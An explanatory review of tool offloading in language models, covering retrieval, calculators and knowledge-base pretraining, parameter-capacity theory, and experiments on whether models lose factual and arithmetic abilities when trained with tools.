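# Tool offloading in language models and the loss of internal capacities

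## What tool offloading is and what counts as losing a capacity

Tool offloading means having a language model call an external program, such as a calculator, database, search engine or code interpreter, instead of doing a task from its own weights. OpenAI and Anthropic both train their models to write such calls. The calls are useful because a calculator does long multiplications without error and a search engine can return this morning's news. The worry is that a model that always has a calculator during training may never learn to add. It may also learn and later lose the skill, or keep the skill but stop using it. People call all of these "loss", though they have different causes and each takes a different experiment to detect.

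### Answering from the weights

A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The computation is mostly multiplication and addition, and the numbers it multiplies by are called weights or parameters. A large model has billions of them.

Training sets these numbers. The training program hides a token, has the model predict it, and then shifts the weights slightly to make the true token more probable. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a sentence with the name of the United Kingdom's currency missing. A network trained on enough text about British money fills the gap with "pound", although no single place in the network holds the word. This makes it hard to find out what a network has stored and where, as Guu and colleagues point out. The network's size also limits how much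 it can store. After training, the weights stay fixed, and only the context, meaning the text the model is processing, differs between requests.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. Two paths run in parallel, one computing roughly how large the answer is and the other computing its last digit exactly, and they combine to give 95. The model learned this method in training. When asked how it got the answer, though, it described the schoolbook procedure of carrying the one, so a model's own account is a poor guide to how it reached a result.

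In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found an intermediate step when a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Activity representing "Dallas" raised activity representing "Texas", which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas activity with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Their method gives a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the model also used a shortcut from question to answer alongside the two-step route. Still, the swap is good evidence that the weights held two separate facts and joined them.

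### The same questions through a tool

Suppose that the application around the model offers a calculator. The sum then takes this course:

1. The application sends the question together with a tool schema, which gives the calculator's name, a description of what it does and the form of its input. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, OpenAI's system inserts the schema into the model's instructions in a syntax on which the model has trained.
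2. The model writes a call in place of an answer: the name of the calculator, with "36 + 59" as its input. The call is text like any other output.
3. The application reads the call and runs the calculator. The model executes nothing and never sees the calculator's code, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains.
4. The application sends a second request, containing the original question, the call and the result, 95.
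5. The model continues from this longer context and writes the answer, which by now is a matter of copying.

Calling a tool doesn't change the model's weights. If a sum it used a tool for comes up again in a new conversation, the model has to call the tool again or work it out. The context also doesn't show where a result came from. In the worked example in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the weather tool returns a fixed phrase from the code, 15 degrees and partly cloudy, and the model receives it just as it would receive a real forecast.

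The work in the Dallas question is harder to divide between the model and the tool. The model might send a search engine the whole question, or it might search for "capital of Texas", having already used its weights to get from Dallas to Texas. Either way, the model still has to notice that a search would help, word the query, and find "Austin" in the snippet that the search returns.

Word problems also involve both setting up a calculation and carrying it out. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bakery that bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and takes back 6 unsold ones. A model working in prose computes 200 − 132 − 6 and answers 62. The subtraction is correct, but the model should have added the returned loaves, which gives 74. A calculator given the same expression would also return 62. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the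 general point that an interpreter runs a wrong program exactly as written. Any claim that a model has "lost arithmetic" therefore has to specify whether the model lost the ability to carry out a calculation or to set one up.

### Where offloading enters

A developer can introduce a tool during pretraining (the long first training on raw text), fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) or reinforcement learning (training by reward for good outcomes), or only through the prompt, when the model is in use.

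REALM, which Guu and colleagues at Google built in 2020, pairs a language model with a retriever, a component that picks passages from a large collection such as Wikipedia. The model predicts the hidden word from the sentence and a retrieved passage together. Written out, the probability of an answer *y* to an input *x* is a sum over passages *z*:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | z, x) · p(z | x)

Here p(z | x) is the retriever's probability of picking a passage, and p(y | z, x) is the model's probability of the right word given that passage. Training raises a passage's score when the passage makes the right word more likely than retrieved passages do on average. If the passage contains "pound", the model's prediction is already nearly right, so there is little error left to train the weights to store the fact.

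Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) followed in the same year and moved the joint training of retriever and generator to fine-tuning. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) trained a pretrained text generator with 400 million parameters together with a pretrained retriever over 21 million Wikipedia passages, using questions and answers. They called the weights "parametric memory" and the index of passages "non-parametric memory", and showed that swapping the index updates what the system can answer. The weights still contributed. On one set of questions, the system got 11.8% right when no retrieved passage contained the answer, presumably by drawing on its weights, perhaps with the help of clues in the passages. An "open-book" score like this therefore measures both memories together.

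REALM and RAG retrieve for every input, whether or not it helps. In program-aided reasoning, introduced in 2022, the model writes the request to the tool itself. Gao and colleagues prompted the model with a few worked examples whose solutions were in Python, and the model then wrote a program for each new problem, which an interpreter ran. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) treats Program-of-Thought, also from 2022, as a closely related method. In this approach, the model offloads work only at inference, and its weights don't change.

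In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, to call tools. They had the model insert candidate calls into ordinary web text, ran the calls, and kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict. They then fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with those calls included. The resulting model writes calls without any examples in its prompt. When it reaches the point where a result should follow, a program pauses generation, runs the tool and inserts the output.

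Reinforcement learning is the latest way of teaching models to use tools. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, from March 2026, starts with demonstrations of search and code tools in the training prompts and gradually removes them until the model calls the tools without them. Commercial models are also trained to use tools. Anthropic says it has optimized Claude on thousands of successful runs with its standard tools for tasks such as editing files, and that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom ones that do the same job.

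Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, distinguish two ways to train a model to supply a fact. In-weight learning trains it to produce the fact itself, and in-tool learning trains it to write the query that fetches the fact. They prove that the parameter count limits how many facts a model can store in its weights, but not how many it can fetch with a tool. A trainer can later move knowledge from look-up into parameters, as in *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026). There, a model that can read retrieved evidence acts as teacher, and training distils what it gained from the evidence into an added parametric memory, so that later questions need no look-up.

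### Three kinds of loss

A capacity is **never acquired** when a model trains with the tool present and its weights never encode what the tool supplied. It is **overwritten** when the weights once encoded it but later training damaged it. It is **present but unused** when the weights still encode it but the model calls the tool anyway, or fails at a task it could have done without the tool.

| Kind of loss | What to compare | Result that points to it |
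| --- | --- | --- |
| Never acquired | A tool-trained model and a matched control, both without the tool | The control scores higher |
| Overwritten | One model before and after tool training, both times without the tool | The later score is lower |
| Present but unused | One trained model, with the tool offered and with it withheld | It answers correctly alone, yet calls the tool or fails when the tool is on offer |

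The table leaves out the easiest experiment, which is to remove the tool from a tool-using model and measure how far its score falls. By itself, this shows only how much the tool was contributing. Gao and colleagues tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, on grade-school word problems in which they had replaced one number with a random integer of up to seven digits. Codex solved 61.2% of them with a Python interpreter and 23.1% when reasoning in prose. The tool cannot have caused Codex to lose a capacity, despite this 38-point gap, because the weights were identical in both conditions. Codex had never been able to do these calculations reliably. When Gao and colleagues compared its reasoning on the small-number and large-number versions of 25 problems, the steps were nearly the same in 16, which indicates that most of the trouble was in the arithmetic rather than the set-up.

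To find out whether a model failed to acquire a capacity because it trained with a tool, one needs to compare it with a matched control, a model trained on the same data in the same way but without the tool. In *More Room for Language*, Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024) pretrained small models in pairs, one with retrieval and one without, and tested all of them without it. The models trained with retrieval did worse on tests of factual knowledge. However, part of a drop in score can come from the removal of the tool itself. Simply cutting the retrieval component out of a trained model made it perform poorly in general, because the rest of the network depended on that component's output. To make the comparison meaningful, they had to replace the component with a simple linear layer and train only that layer.

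Testing for overwriting requires comparing a model before and after tool training. *Factored Agents* (2025) does this by comparing a base model with its tool-trained version on two reasoning benchmarks. But any further training can harm a model, with or without tools, so the test also needs a control trained on the same text without tool calls to show whether tool training caused the decline. Schick and colleagues included such a control for Toolformer by fine-tuning a second copy of GPT-J on the same web text with no tool calls in it. That copy's score fell from 18.2% to 13.7% on questions asked in Chinese and from 8.2% to 4.6% on questions in Arabic. If they had compared Toolformer only with the original GPT-J, they could easily have blamed the tools for a decline that the web text caused.

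It is well established that one way of answering can displace another, though the clearest example runs in the opposite direction from tool offloading. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) reports that making real language models memorize more information can overwrite their ability to pick up an answer from the context. *Towards Practical Tool Usage for Continually Learning LLMs* (2024) found that tool-using models forgot more but also learned new tasks better, and argues that forgetting may be desirable if what is lost is no longer relevant. That argument is reasonable for facts that change, such as the name of a head of government, but weaker for addition, which does not go out of date.

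A capacity that is present but unused can be observed in a single model without retraining. Toolformer has a setting that controls how readily it calls a tool. On a set of factual statements, raising that setting increased the share of items on which it called a tool from 40.3% to 98.1%, with no change to the weights. The model completes 34.9% of the statements correctly with calls switched off, so at the higher setting, for at least 33 of every 100 statements, it called a tool when it could have completed the statement alone. This is tool overuse, and it can be detected from a record of calls and the tool-free score on the same items.

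A tool counts as withheld here only if the model has no access to it and the prompt contains no tool schema. Tool-free accuracy is the model's score under that condition, and tool-available accuracy is its score when it may call tools. In an intermediate condition, the model cannot make calls, but its habit of calling tools remains, and the schema may too. Schick and colleagues disabled calls by setting the probability of the token that opens a call to zero, and OpenAI offers developers a setting that imitates passing no tools. A low score when calls are blocked this way could mean that the model lacks the capacity, or that it was going to call a tool and had to improvise when it could not. Running the same questions again with no trace of the tool in the prompt helps to distinguish these two explanations.

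## Theory: the cost of keeping facts and arithmetic in the weights

Every fact that a language model stores in its weights uses part of a fixed supply of parameters. Theorists have worked out roughly how many parameters facts take up and how many a model saves by looking them up instead. The saving for facts is large, and the evidence for it is good. The theory for arithmetic is much weaker, because a model can learn to add without memorising sums. Even if offloading facts or arithmetic saves parameters, this does not prove that the model loses the ability to do the task itself.

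### The price of a fact

Houliston and colleagues treat a fact as a triple of name, attribute and value, such as (Thierry de Sienne, birthplace, Germany). A thousand people with four attributes each make 4,000 facts. Their lower bound on model size comes from counting. A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) possible settings. Two databases that differ in even one fact need different settings, because one model can't give two answers to the same question. A type of model that can learn any database must therefore have at least as many settings as there are possible databases. Taking logarithms gives

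P ≥ (|N| / b) · Σ_a log₂|V_a|

where |N| is the number of names and |V_a| is the number of values that attribute *a* can take. Twice as many people need twice as many parameters.

The argument assumes nothing about how the network works or how it is trained, so it is hard to dispute. But it describes a worst case, in which the facts follow no pattern. Real facts often do follow patterns, and Houliston and colleagues tested the effect of such patterns by making members of the same invented family share their birthplace, address and occupation. The more the relatives had in common, the smaller the model needed to recall the database.

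In practice, a 16-bit parameter holds far less than 16 bits of knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented biographies. They calculated the minimum number of bits needed to write down what each model had learned and divided it by the number of parameters. The result was about 2 bits per parameter across many model sizes and data formats, provided that each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training.

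A billion facts, each with one of about 1,000 possible values, come to about 10 billion bits, because picking one value out of 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model needs about 5 billion parameters to hold them. This estimate leaves out the names, which the model also has to store, but names can take few bits. Allen-Zhu and Li's largest set of biographies covered 20 million people, whose names came from 160 million possible ones. Identifying which names were used takes a little over 4 bits per person, compared with nearly 48 bits for everything else about them.

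Five billion parameters is modest for a current model, so repeating the facts in training is probably the larger burden. If one statement of a fact takes ten tokens, showing a model a billion facts 1,000 times each takes 10 trillion tokens. With only 100 exposures per fact, Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. It fell by a further factor of 20 when they mixed in seven junk tokens for every useful one. Looking facts up therefore saves the most when the facts are rare and the training text is noisy.

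Other measurements of capacity give different figures. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, and measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that learned random labels, and describes this as the amount the models achieved, not the maximum possible.

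| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Parameters for a billion 10-bit facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 5 billion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 10 billion |
| Morris and colleagues, random data | 3.6 | 2.8 billion |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, random labels | 0.78 | 13 billion |

The estimates differ by a factor of nearly five, but in all this work capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) studies a much simpler system, a single matrix with d² weights, and the same holds there. The matrix's accuracy on p associations depends on p log p / d², so a matrix with more weights can hold correspondingly more associations.

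Released models show a similar dependence on size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote a test of 1,400 factual questions, ranging from well known to very obscure, and calibrated it on 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the parameter count, which accounted for 91% of the variation. Newer models did about as well as older ones of the same size, although reasoning ability per parameter has improved a great deal. Developers taught more and more models to use tools over this period, so the result is weak evidence that tool training hasn't caused models to lose much factual knowledge. The evidence is weak because the training text also changed.

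### The price of a look-up

Houliston and colleagues then let the model query a database. They construct a transformer of at most eight layers that can answer any question of this form about any such database. Asked where Thierry de Sienne was born, it proceeds as follows:

1. It recognises from the wording that the question concerns a birthplace.
2. It writes the opening of the query, FIND birthplace FOR.
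3. It copies the name from the question, token by token.
4. It copies the database's reply, Germany, into its answer.

The network's weights must encode the attributes and how to phrase a query for each one, but no facts about Thierry de Sienne. The number of parameters grows at most with the square of the number of attributes and doesn't depend on how many people the database covers, as long as names and questions stay below a maximum length. The facts still take up space, but in the database, where storage is cheap.

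This proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The construction also requires the question to give the name exactly as it appears in the database.

In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) built a working system of this kind. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write a query before stating a fact. They took 99 relations, which correspond to Houliston and colleagues' attributes, from the general-purpose knowledge base YAGO and gave each one a new token. Adding a relation therefore adds a few parameters to the model, while adding a fact adds none. They masked the loss on the values returned by queries so that the models weren't trained to predict them. However, matching names to entries required more components than the proof suggests. One program proposed ten candidate entries and a separate model with 1.7 billion parameters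 chose among them, so the smallest fine-tuned model depended on another nearly three times its size.

Crespin and colleagues also made every query fail by emptying the knowledge base. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Averaged over four model sizes, perplexity on the YAGO texts rose from 5.89 with a working knowledge base to 7.40 with an empty one. A matched control scored 7.03. Some of this small gap arises because the score for the tool-trained models includes the query tokens they write. Their training had also prepared them for failed queries, since one in ten came back empty.

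When Crespin and colleagues removed all the queries from the test texts, average perplexity rose to 8.75. This increase is hard to interpret. It looks more like a loss of knowledge, but a model trained to write a query before each fact will give a low probability to text that skips the query, even if its weights store the fact.

### Memorising first, querying later

To test their theorems, Houliston and colleagues trained very small transformers from scratch, with between 2,000 and 600,000 parameters. The training data gave the birthplace, birth date, address and occupation of invented people. For each size of database, they looked for the smallest model that could recall at least 95% of the facts. Without a tool, this model's size grew linearly with the number of facts, at about 8.14 parameters per fact plus a constant of 5,171. An average fact in these databases carries 7.8 bits, so the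 models stored slightly less than 1 bit per parameter, near the low end of the estimates above.

Models trained with the database also had to grow with it up to about 1,000 facts, but beyond that the size they needed hardly changed. Houliston and colleagues tested these models on databases of facts they had never seen. Models trained on fewer than about 1,000 facts did worse than a model that gives one fixed answer to every question. They had memorised their training facts even though they could query a database. Models trained on more facts wrote queries that also worked on new databases. Houliston and colleagues compare the change to grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples learns the underlying rule late and quite suddenly.

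So having a tool during training doesn't by itself stop a model from memorising. In this experiment, models switched from memorising to querying only once there were enough facts to make the general method worth learning. Houliston and colleagues report no test of the querying models without the database, so they didn't measure how many facts those models held. But their lower bound implies that if the database keeps growing and the model doesn't, the model must eventually lack most of the database's facts. Of the three kinds of loss, this is the one in which the model never acquired the facts, and experiments on larger pretrained models measure it directly.

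### Adding facts to a model that already knows others

Houliston and colleagues also worked with six existing models from the SmolLM 2 and Llama 3 families, with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 500 to 50,000 invented facts, either to memorise the facts or to query for them. They used HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible of four continuations, as a rough check on general language ability.

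Memorising lowered HellaSwag accuracy, most of all in small models with many facts to learn. Larger models lost less accuracy but still declined beyond about 10,000 facts. Models that learned to query kept almost all of their accuracy. With 500 facts, each kept at least 98% of its original score.

Training facts into the weights overwrote some of the models' existing abilities, and using a tool avoided this, which is the reverse of the usual worry about tools. Part of the difference may come from the amount of training. The models learned the query format in fewer than 20 steps, while memorising a large database took far more. But HellaSwag accuracy fell mostly early in the memorising runs, so the extra steps can't explain all of the damage.

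Houliston and colleagues also mention that tool training was slightly unstable, and that stopping it early, once the model could write queries, helped prevent a loss of capability. A commercial developer who teaches a model to use many tools over a long training run can't stop after 20 steps, so the good HellaSwag scores may not carry over to that setting. HellaSwag is also a poor test for the losses at issue here, since a model could keep its score while getting worse at arithmetic or forgetting specific facts.

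### Why arithmetic is different

Li argues that a skill can be compressed into fewer parameters, while an arbitrary fact can't. Anyone who knows how to add can work out 237 + 321, but nobody can work out where Thierry de Sienne was born from the rest of what they know. Li excluded from the test any question that a model could answer by rule, such as arithmetic on years.

In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) treat arithmetic as a matter of memory. They consider a model that learns from labelled examples to check whether a + b = c, where a and b are whole numbers below M. They measure memorisation by the mutual information between the training examples and the weights, which is the number of bits the weights contain about those particular examples. They find that any learner that makes almost no errors must store on the order of M³ bits without a tool, but needs to store none with one.

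The M³ comes from counting triples (a, b, c), of which there are about 2 billion for numbers below 1,000. If each true-or-false label takes 1 bit and each parameter stores 2 bits, the labels would fill a model with a billion parameters.

But this would be a very wasteful way to check sums. Even a model that relied on memory could store one sum for each pair of numbers, which takes a million entries of 11 bits, or about 5.5 million parameters. A model that had learned to add digit by digit would need far fewer. Its weights could also be the same whichever examples it had trained on, so by Kang and colleagues' measure it would have memorised zero bits. They use the same reasoning to get zero for a model with a tool.

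Kang and colleagues' M³ bound therefore holds for a model that, in their proof's wording, "directly memorizes" the triples. It doesn't hold for every accurate learner, although their lemma is worded as if it did. They do call the analysis simplified and idealised, but the question of losing arithmetic depends on whether the model stores a table or learns a rule.

Their experiment doesn't fit the table picture well either. They asked Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to check calculations on three to ten three-digit numbers, reasoning step by step. The smaller model got much worse as the calculations got longer, while the larger one stayed stable. Letting the smaller model write and run code removed most of its decline. Ten three-digit numbers can be combined in more than 10²⁹ ways, so the larger model can't have been looking up whole calculations. More likely, both models worked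 through the numbers one at a time and the smaller one made mistakes more often. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time gets all nine steps of a ten-number calculation right only 83% of the time.

Evidence from inside a model also suggests that the weights don't hold a full table of sums. In Anthropic's example of Claude adding 36 and 59, the path for the last digit could be a small table, but it would need to cover only 100 pairs of digits, however long the numbers were. Claude seems to combine memory and method, which takes far less storage than memorizing every sum. However, one sum of two-digit numbers is thin evidence about arithmetic in general.

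A complete multiplication table would be too large to store in a model's weights. There are 10 billion pairs of numbers with up to five digits, and their products take about 33 bits each, so the table would fill about 165 billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter. The schoolbook method requires storing only the 100 products of single digits, but multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25 lookups and then a long addition with carries. Unless the model writes out the intermediate steps, it has to do all this in a fixed number of layers before it writes its next token. A calculator therefore mostly reduces the model's computation and mistakes, and does little to reduce the storage it needs.

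The capacity argument is therefore a poor guide to what tool training does to arithmetic. Not learning a million birthplaces saves a model millions of bits, but not learning to add saves very few, so a shortage of parameters is no reason to expect addition to disappear.

### From cheaper to lost

The title of the workshop version of Houliston and colleagues' paper, *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*, accurately describes what they proved about facts. But a more scalable alternative doesn't by itself make a model lose an ability. Either training has to fail to build the ability or something has to remove it, and model size determines this only when there are more facts than the weights can hold. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalise. A model with spare capacity might store a fact and also learn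 to query for it, if its training still rewards predicting the fact. Biology and the study of human skill both offer accounts of how reliable outside help can lead to a loss of ability.

In 2012, the biologists Jeffrey Morris, Richard Lenski and Erik Zinser proposed the Black Queen Hypothesis to explain how microbes can lose genes whose products their neighbours supply. *Prochlorococcus*, a common ocean bacterium, lacks the enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide and survives because other microbes remove the chemical from the water. Making the enzyme takes resources, so cells without the gene can outgrow cells with it, as long as enough neighbours keep producing the enzyme. Training with a tight parameter budget is somewhat similar, since whatever a model doesn't store leaves room for something else. The comparison no longer holds once training ends, because the weights of a deployed model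 don't mutate and a fact that nobody asks about doesn't make the model more expensive to run. Developers can also keep a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, from before tool training, while a cell has no backup of a gene it has lost.

Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, models what happens to people who use tools. Competence, ι, is how well a person does once the tool is gone, and reliance, x, is the share of steps they hand over to it. Competence changes at the rate

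dι/dt = r(1 − x)(ι_max − ι) − μxι

Competence grows towards a ceiling, ι_max, at a rate set by r when people do steps themselves, and erodes at a rate set by μ when they hand steps over. Reliance grows when the tool is more available and when competence has dropped below a threshold. With Krakauer's baseline settings, competence collapses to about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 once the tool's availability passes about 0.87, and recovers only when availability falls below about 0.38. Between those two levels, a person who learned the skill before getting the tool can stay competent while another with the same tool stays dependent. Krakauer supports the erosion term with a meta-analysis of 53 studies of human skill loss, but rates the evidence for two stable states as moderate and indirect.

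The erosion term has no counterpart in a deployed language model, because the model's weights are fixed. After sending a million sums to a calculator, it can still add exactly as well as before. The large gap between collapse and recovery doesn't apply either if the developer has kept a checkpoint from before the damage, because loading it restores the ability at once. The other half of the equation applies better, at least to training, because a model that hands every sum to a calculator while it trains gets no practice at doing them itself. If it has trained that way from the start, an old checkpoint won't help, because no earlier version could add.

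## Experiments that build look-up into pretraining

Several groups have pretrained models with an outside source of facts and then tested them without it. In most of these tests, the models recalled fewer facts than matched controls. Some developers want this result, because they can easily correct or delete a fact that isn't in the weights. How much a model fails to learn depends on how reliably the source supplied facts during training and on whether the training objective included those facts.

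### Pretraining with a paraphrase of the answer

Samuel and colleagues used paraphrases in place of a real retriever, which sometimes returns irrelevant passages and so makes it hard to know how much it helped a model. They had another language model reword every passage in the most visited tenth of English Wikipedia's articles, about 400 million words. During pretraining, one part of the network read the reworded passage while another part filled in words missing from the original. If "pound" was missing from the original, for example, the paraphrase would normally still contain it. The paraphrases kept the meaning but shared few phrases with the original, so the network couldn't do the task by copying whole sentences.

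Samuel and colleagues trained eight models. Six formed three pairs, at about 9, 28 and 98 million parameters, with one model in each pair given paraphrases and the other not. The remaining two had 98 million parameters and received an irrelevant passage some of the time, one a quarter of the time and the other half. Before testing, the researchers replaced the part that reads paraphrases with the simple linear layer described earlier. On LAMBADA, a test of understanding long passages, the two smaller retrieval models got 19% and 26% right with this layer and almost nothing right without it. The layer gave the control models no consistent advantage, so it doesn't seem to add knowledge of its own.

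| Training of the 98-million-parameter model | SQuAD facts | T-REx facts | LAMBADA | Syntax probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No paraphrases (matched control) | 32.1 | 53.6 | 46.0 | 78.1 |
| Paraphrases, half irrelevant | 23.2 | 49.1 | 43.2 | 79.8 |
| Paraphrases, a quarter irrelevant | 23.4 | 48.3 | 40.6 | 79.9 |
| Paraphrases, all relevant | 15.8 | 41.5 | 37.5 | 80.2 |

In the two fact tests, the model fills a gap in a statement. It scores 100 if the right word is its first guess, 50 if it is the second, 33 if it is the third, and so on. The SQuAD score halves, but that test has only 221 facts. T-REx has 22,550 facts and is better evidence. The T-REx score falls by a little under a quarter, and the share of facts the model gets right on its first guess falls from 43% to 30%.

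Samuel and colleagues report that the separation between knowledge of the world and knowledge of language grows with model size. Their SQuAD results fit this, with a gap of 4 points in the smallest models and 16 in the largest. On T-REx, however, the gap is widest in the smallest models, at almost 16 points, compared with 12 in the largest. With only three model sizes, all below 100 million parameters, the results don't establish a trend in either direction.

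The drop on LAMBADA is more surprising, because that test has little to do with facts. The model supplies a missing word that depends on something several sentences back. In one item, a man called Shane leads a woman towards a dock, and the missing word is his name as she speaks to him. Samuel and colleagues argue that the paraphrase gave the network the wider context, so the part that reads the original text got less practice at tracking it. LAMBADA scores clearly improved when they reconnected the retrieval part at test time, which fits this explanation. They had set out to supply facts from outside, but the models also learned less of this reading skill.

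The syntax probe measures how well a simple classifier can recover the grammatical links between words from the model's internal activity. The score rose slightly, which led Samuel and colleagues to conclude that the network used the parameters it saved on facts for grammar. This is plausible, but the facts could be missing even without a shortage of parameters. As with REALM, a model that can read the answer has little error to learn from, however much room its weights have. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

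Including some irrelevant passages in pretraining may be an easy way to limit the loss of factual knowledge. When a quarter of the passages were irrelevant, the model recovered more than half of the lost T-REx score and kept nearly all of the gain in syntax. Raising the share to half added less than a point on T-REx, though it helped more on LAMBADA. A model can apparently learn many of the facts by training without relevant passages only some of the time, but even the model with half irrelevant passages stayed 4.5 points below the control on T-REx.

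### Leaving facts out of the training objective

A model with a paraphrase in front of it still trains on the missing word, so it may learn the fact anyway. Loss masking removes that training signal. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, used it to pretrain models with between 124 and 382 million parameters on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Later work calls these limited-memory language models. The method has three stages, which a sentence about Napoleon's birth illustrates:

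1. **Annotation.** A separate language model reads the training text and marks its facts. Just before the date of Napoleon's birth, it inserts a query ("Napoleon", "birth date") and the value that the query returns, August 15, 1769. The same triple goes into the knowledge base, which ends up with 54.6 million of them.
2. **Training.** The model trains on the ordinary words, on the query and on the date where it appears in the original sentence. The training objective skips the returned value. The model therefore learns when to ask, how to word the query, and how to copy a value that stands just before the gap.
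3. **Use.** When the model writes a query, a program finds the closest match in the knowledge base and inserts its value into the text.

Written out, the loss is

L(θ) = −Σ_{t ∈ I} log p_θ(x_t | x_<t)

where θ stands for the weights, x_t is the token at position t, x_<t is everything before it, and I is the set of positions that count. I leaves out the returned values and the marker that closes a look-up. Without this exclusion, every query in the training text would be a question followed by its answer, and the model would be drilled in exactly the facts that the knowledge base is there to hold.

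The date in the original sentence does count in training, but the model can get it right by copying, so it almost never has to produce a marked fact with nothing to copy from.

Zhao and colleagues then disconnected the knowledge base and measured the percentage of T-REx statements that each model completed correctly. All four models scored 8.5 to 13.5 points below their matched controls. The largest completed 58.1% with the knowledge base and 38.5% without it, while its control completed 52.0%. Of the 19.6-point drop, 6.1 points were the knowledge base's gain over the control, and the other 13.5 were recall that ordinary training on the same text would have produced.

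### A larger test with the knowledge base switched off

In July 2026, a team that included several of the same researchers extended the method to general web text in *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Its knowledge base holds short pieces of text taken directly from documents instead of rigid triples, which can express only some kinds of facts. To look something up, the model writes a single marker rather than a query in words. The program then takes the model's internal activity at that point, a list of numbers, and searches for the stored entry with the most similar numbers.

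To make this search work, Feldman and colleagues paired every marked fact with a question that the fact answers. Training adds a second term to the masked loss:

L = L_text + 0.25 · L_match

L_match is low when the model's activity just before a fact is similar to its activity after reading the matching question and different from its activity after reading the other questions in the batch. This method produced a knowledge base of about 240 million entries from Wikipedia alone.

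The annotation program caught 97% of the facts in a sample of 25 Wikipedia articles, so it left few facts unmasked during training. It also marked some text that wasn't a new fact, so the masking covered slightly more than it should have.

One model with 360 million parameters was trained, alongside a matched control, on Wikipedia and 90 billion tokens of educational web pages. The knowledge base was switched off by making it nearly impossible for the model to write the look-up markers.

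| Test | With the knowledge base | Knowledge base off | Matched control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 36.9 | 9.2 | 18.6 |
| T-REx (completing factual statements) | 54.5 | 33.3 | 50.5 |
| PopQA (little-known subjects) | 50.6 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 21.7 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| FactScore (accuracy of biographies) | 33.3 | 16.2 | 11.9 |

With the knowledge base off, the model answers half as many TriviaQA questions as the control and completes a third fewer T-REx statements. Both gaps far exceed the sampling error of about one point. On PopQA and SimpleQA, the differences are within the noise, probably because a control this small can answer few of those questions either. This kind of loss can only appear on facts that ordinary training would have taught the model, so tests of obscure knowledge are poorly suited to detecting it in small models.

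More training text widened the gap on TriviaQA. When trained only on Wikipedia, the model with its knowledge base off scored 6.0 and the control scored 7.5. Adding web text raised the control's score by 11 points and the other model's by only 3. On T-REx, both improved by similar amounts, and the model without its knowledge base stayed well behind. Some of the score it still gets probably comes from statements whose wording makes the answer easy to guess. For example, one T-REx item describes an Indian man born in 1968 and asks for his occupation. The answer, "actor", is a reasonable guess for someone famous enough to have a Wikipedia article.

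Disabling look-up may exaggerate the loss, because it blocks the model's calls without removing its tendency to make them. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Feldman and colleagues tried a repair like Samuel and colleagues' linear layer, which would have helped to distinguish facts the model lacks from facts it has but can't produce.

Other evidence suggests that many of the facts really are missing from the weights. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented authors and tracked how well they predicted the values that look-ups return. The error on these values fell quickly under ordinary training but stayed high under masking. This method tests the weights without asking the model to answer a question. However, the result comes from fine-tuning, and models are trained on far more text in pretraining.

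### Why biographies came out better

FactScore is the exception to the losses, since all three of Feldman and colleagues' models beat their controls on it with the knowledge base off. The model writes a short biography, a program splits it into separate claims, and the score is the share of claims that a reference source supports. The two models trained only on Wikipedia scored 18.0 and 18.7, against 10.4 and 10.0 for their controls.

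This doesn't necessarily mean the models know more about the people. FactScore measures how much of what a model writes is true, so a model can score well by writing vague biographies. "She was an American writer" is less likely to contain an error than a sentence with a birthplace, a year and a publisher. A model trained to look up specifics may write fewer of them when it can't look them up, while the control includes them and gets many wrong. That would be consistent with worse recall on T-REx and TriviaQA, where each question requires a particular answer. Checking this would require counting the specific claims in each biography written with the knowledge base off.

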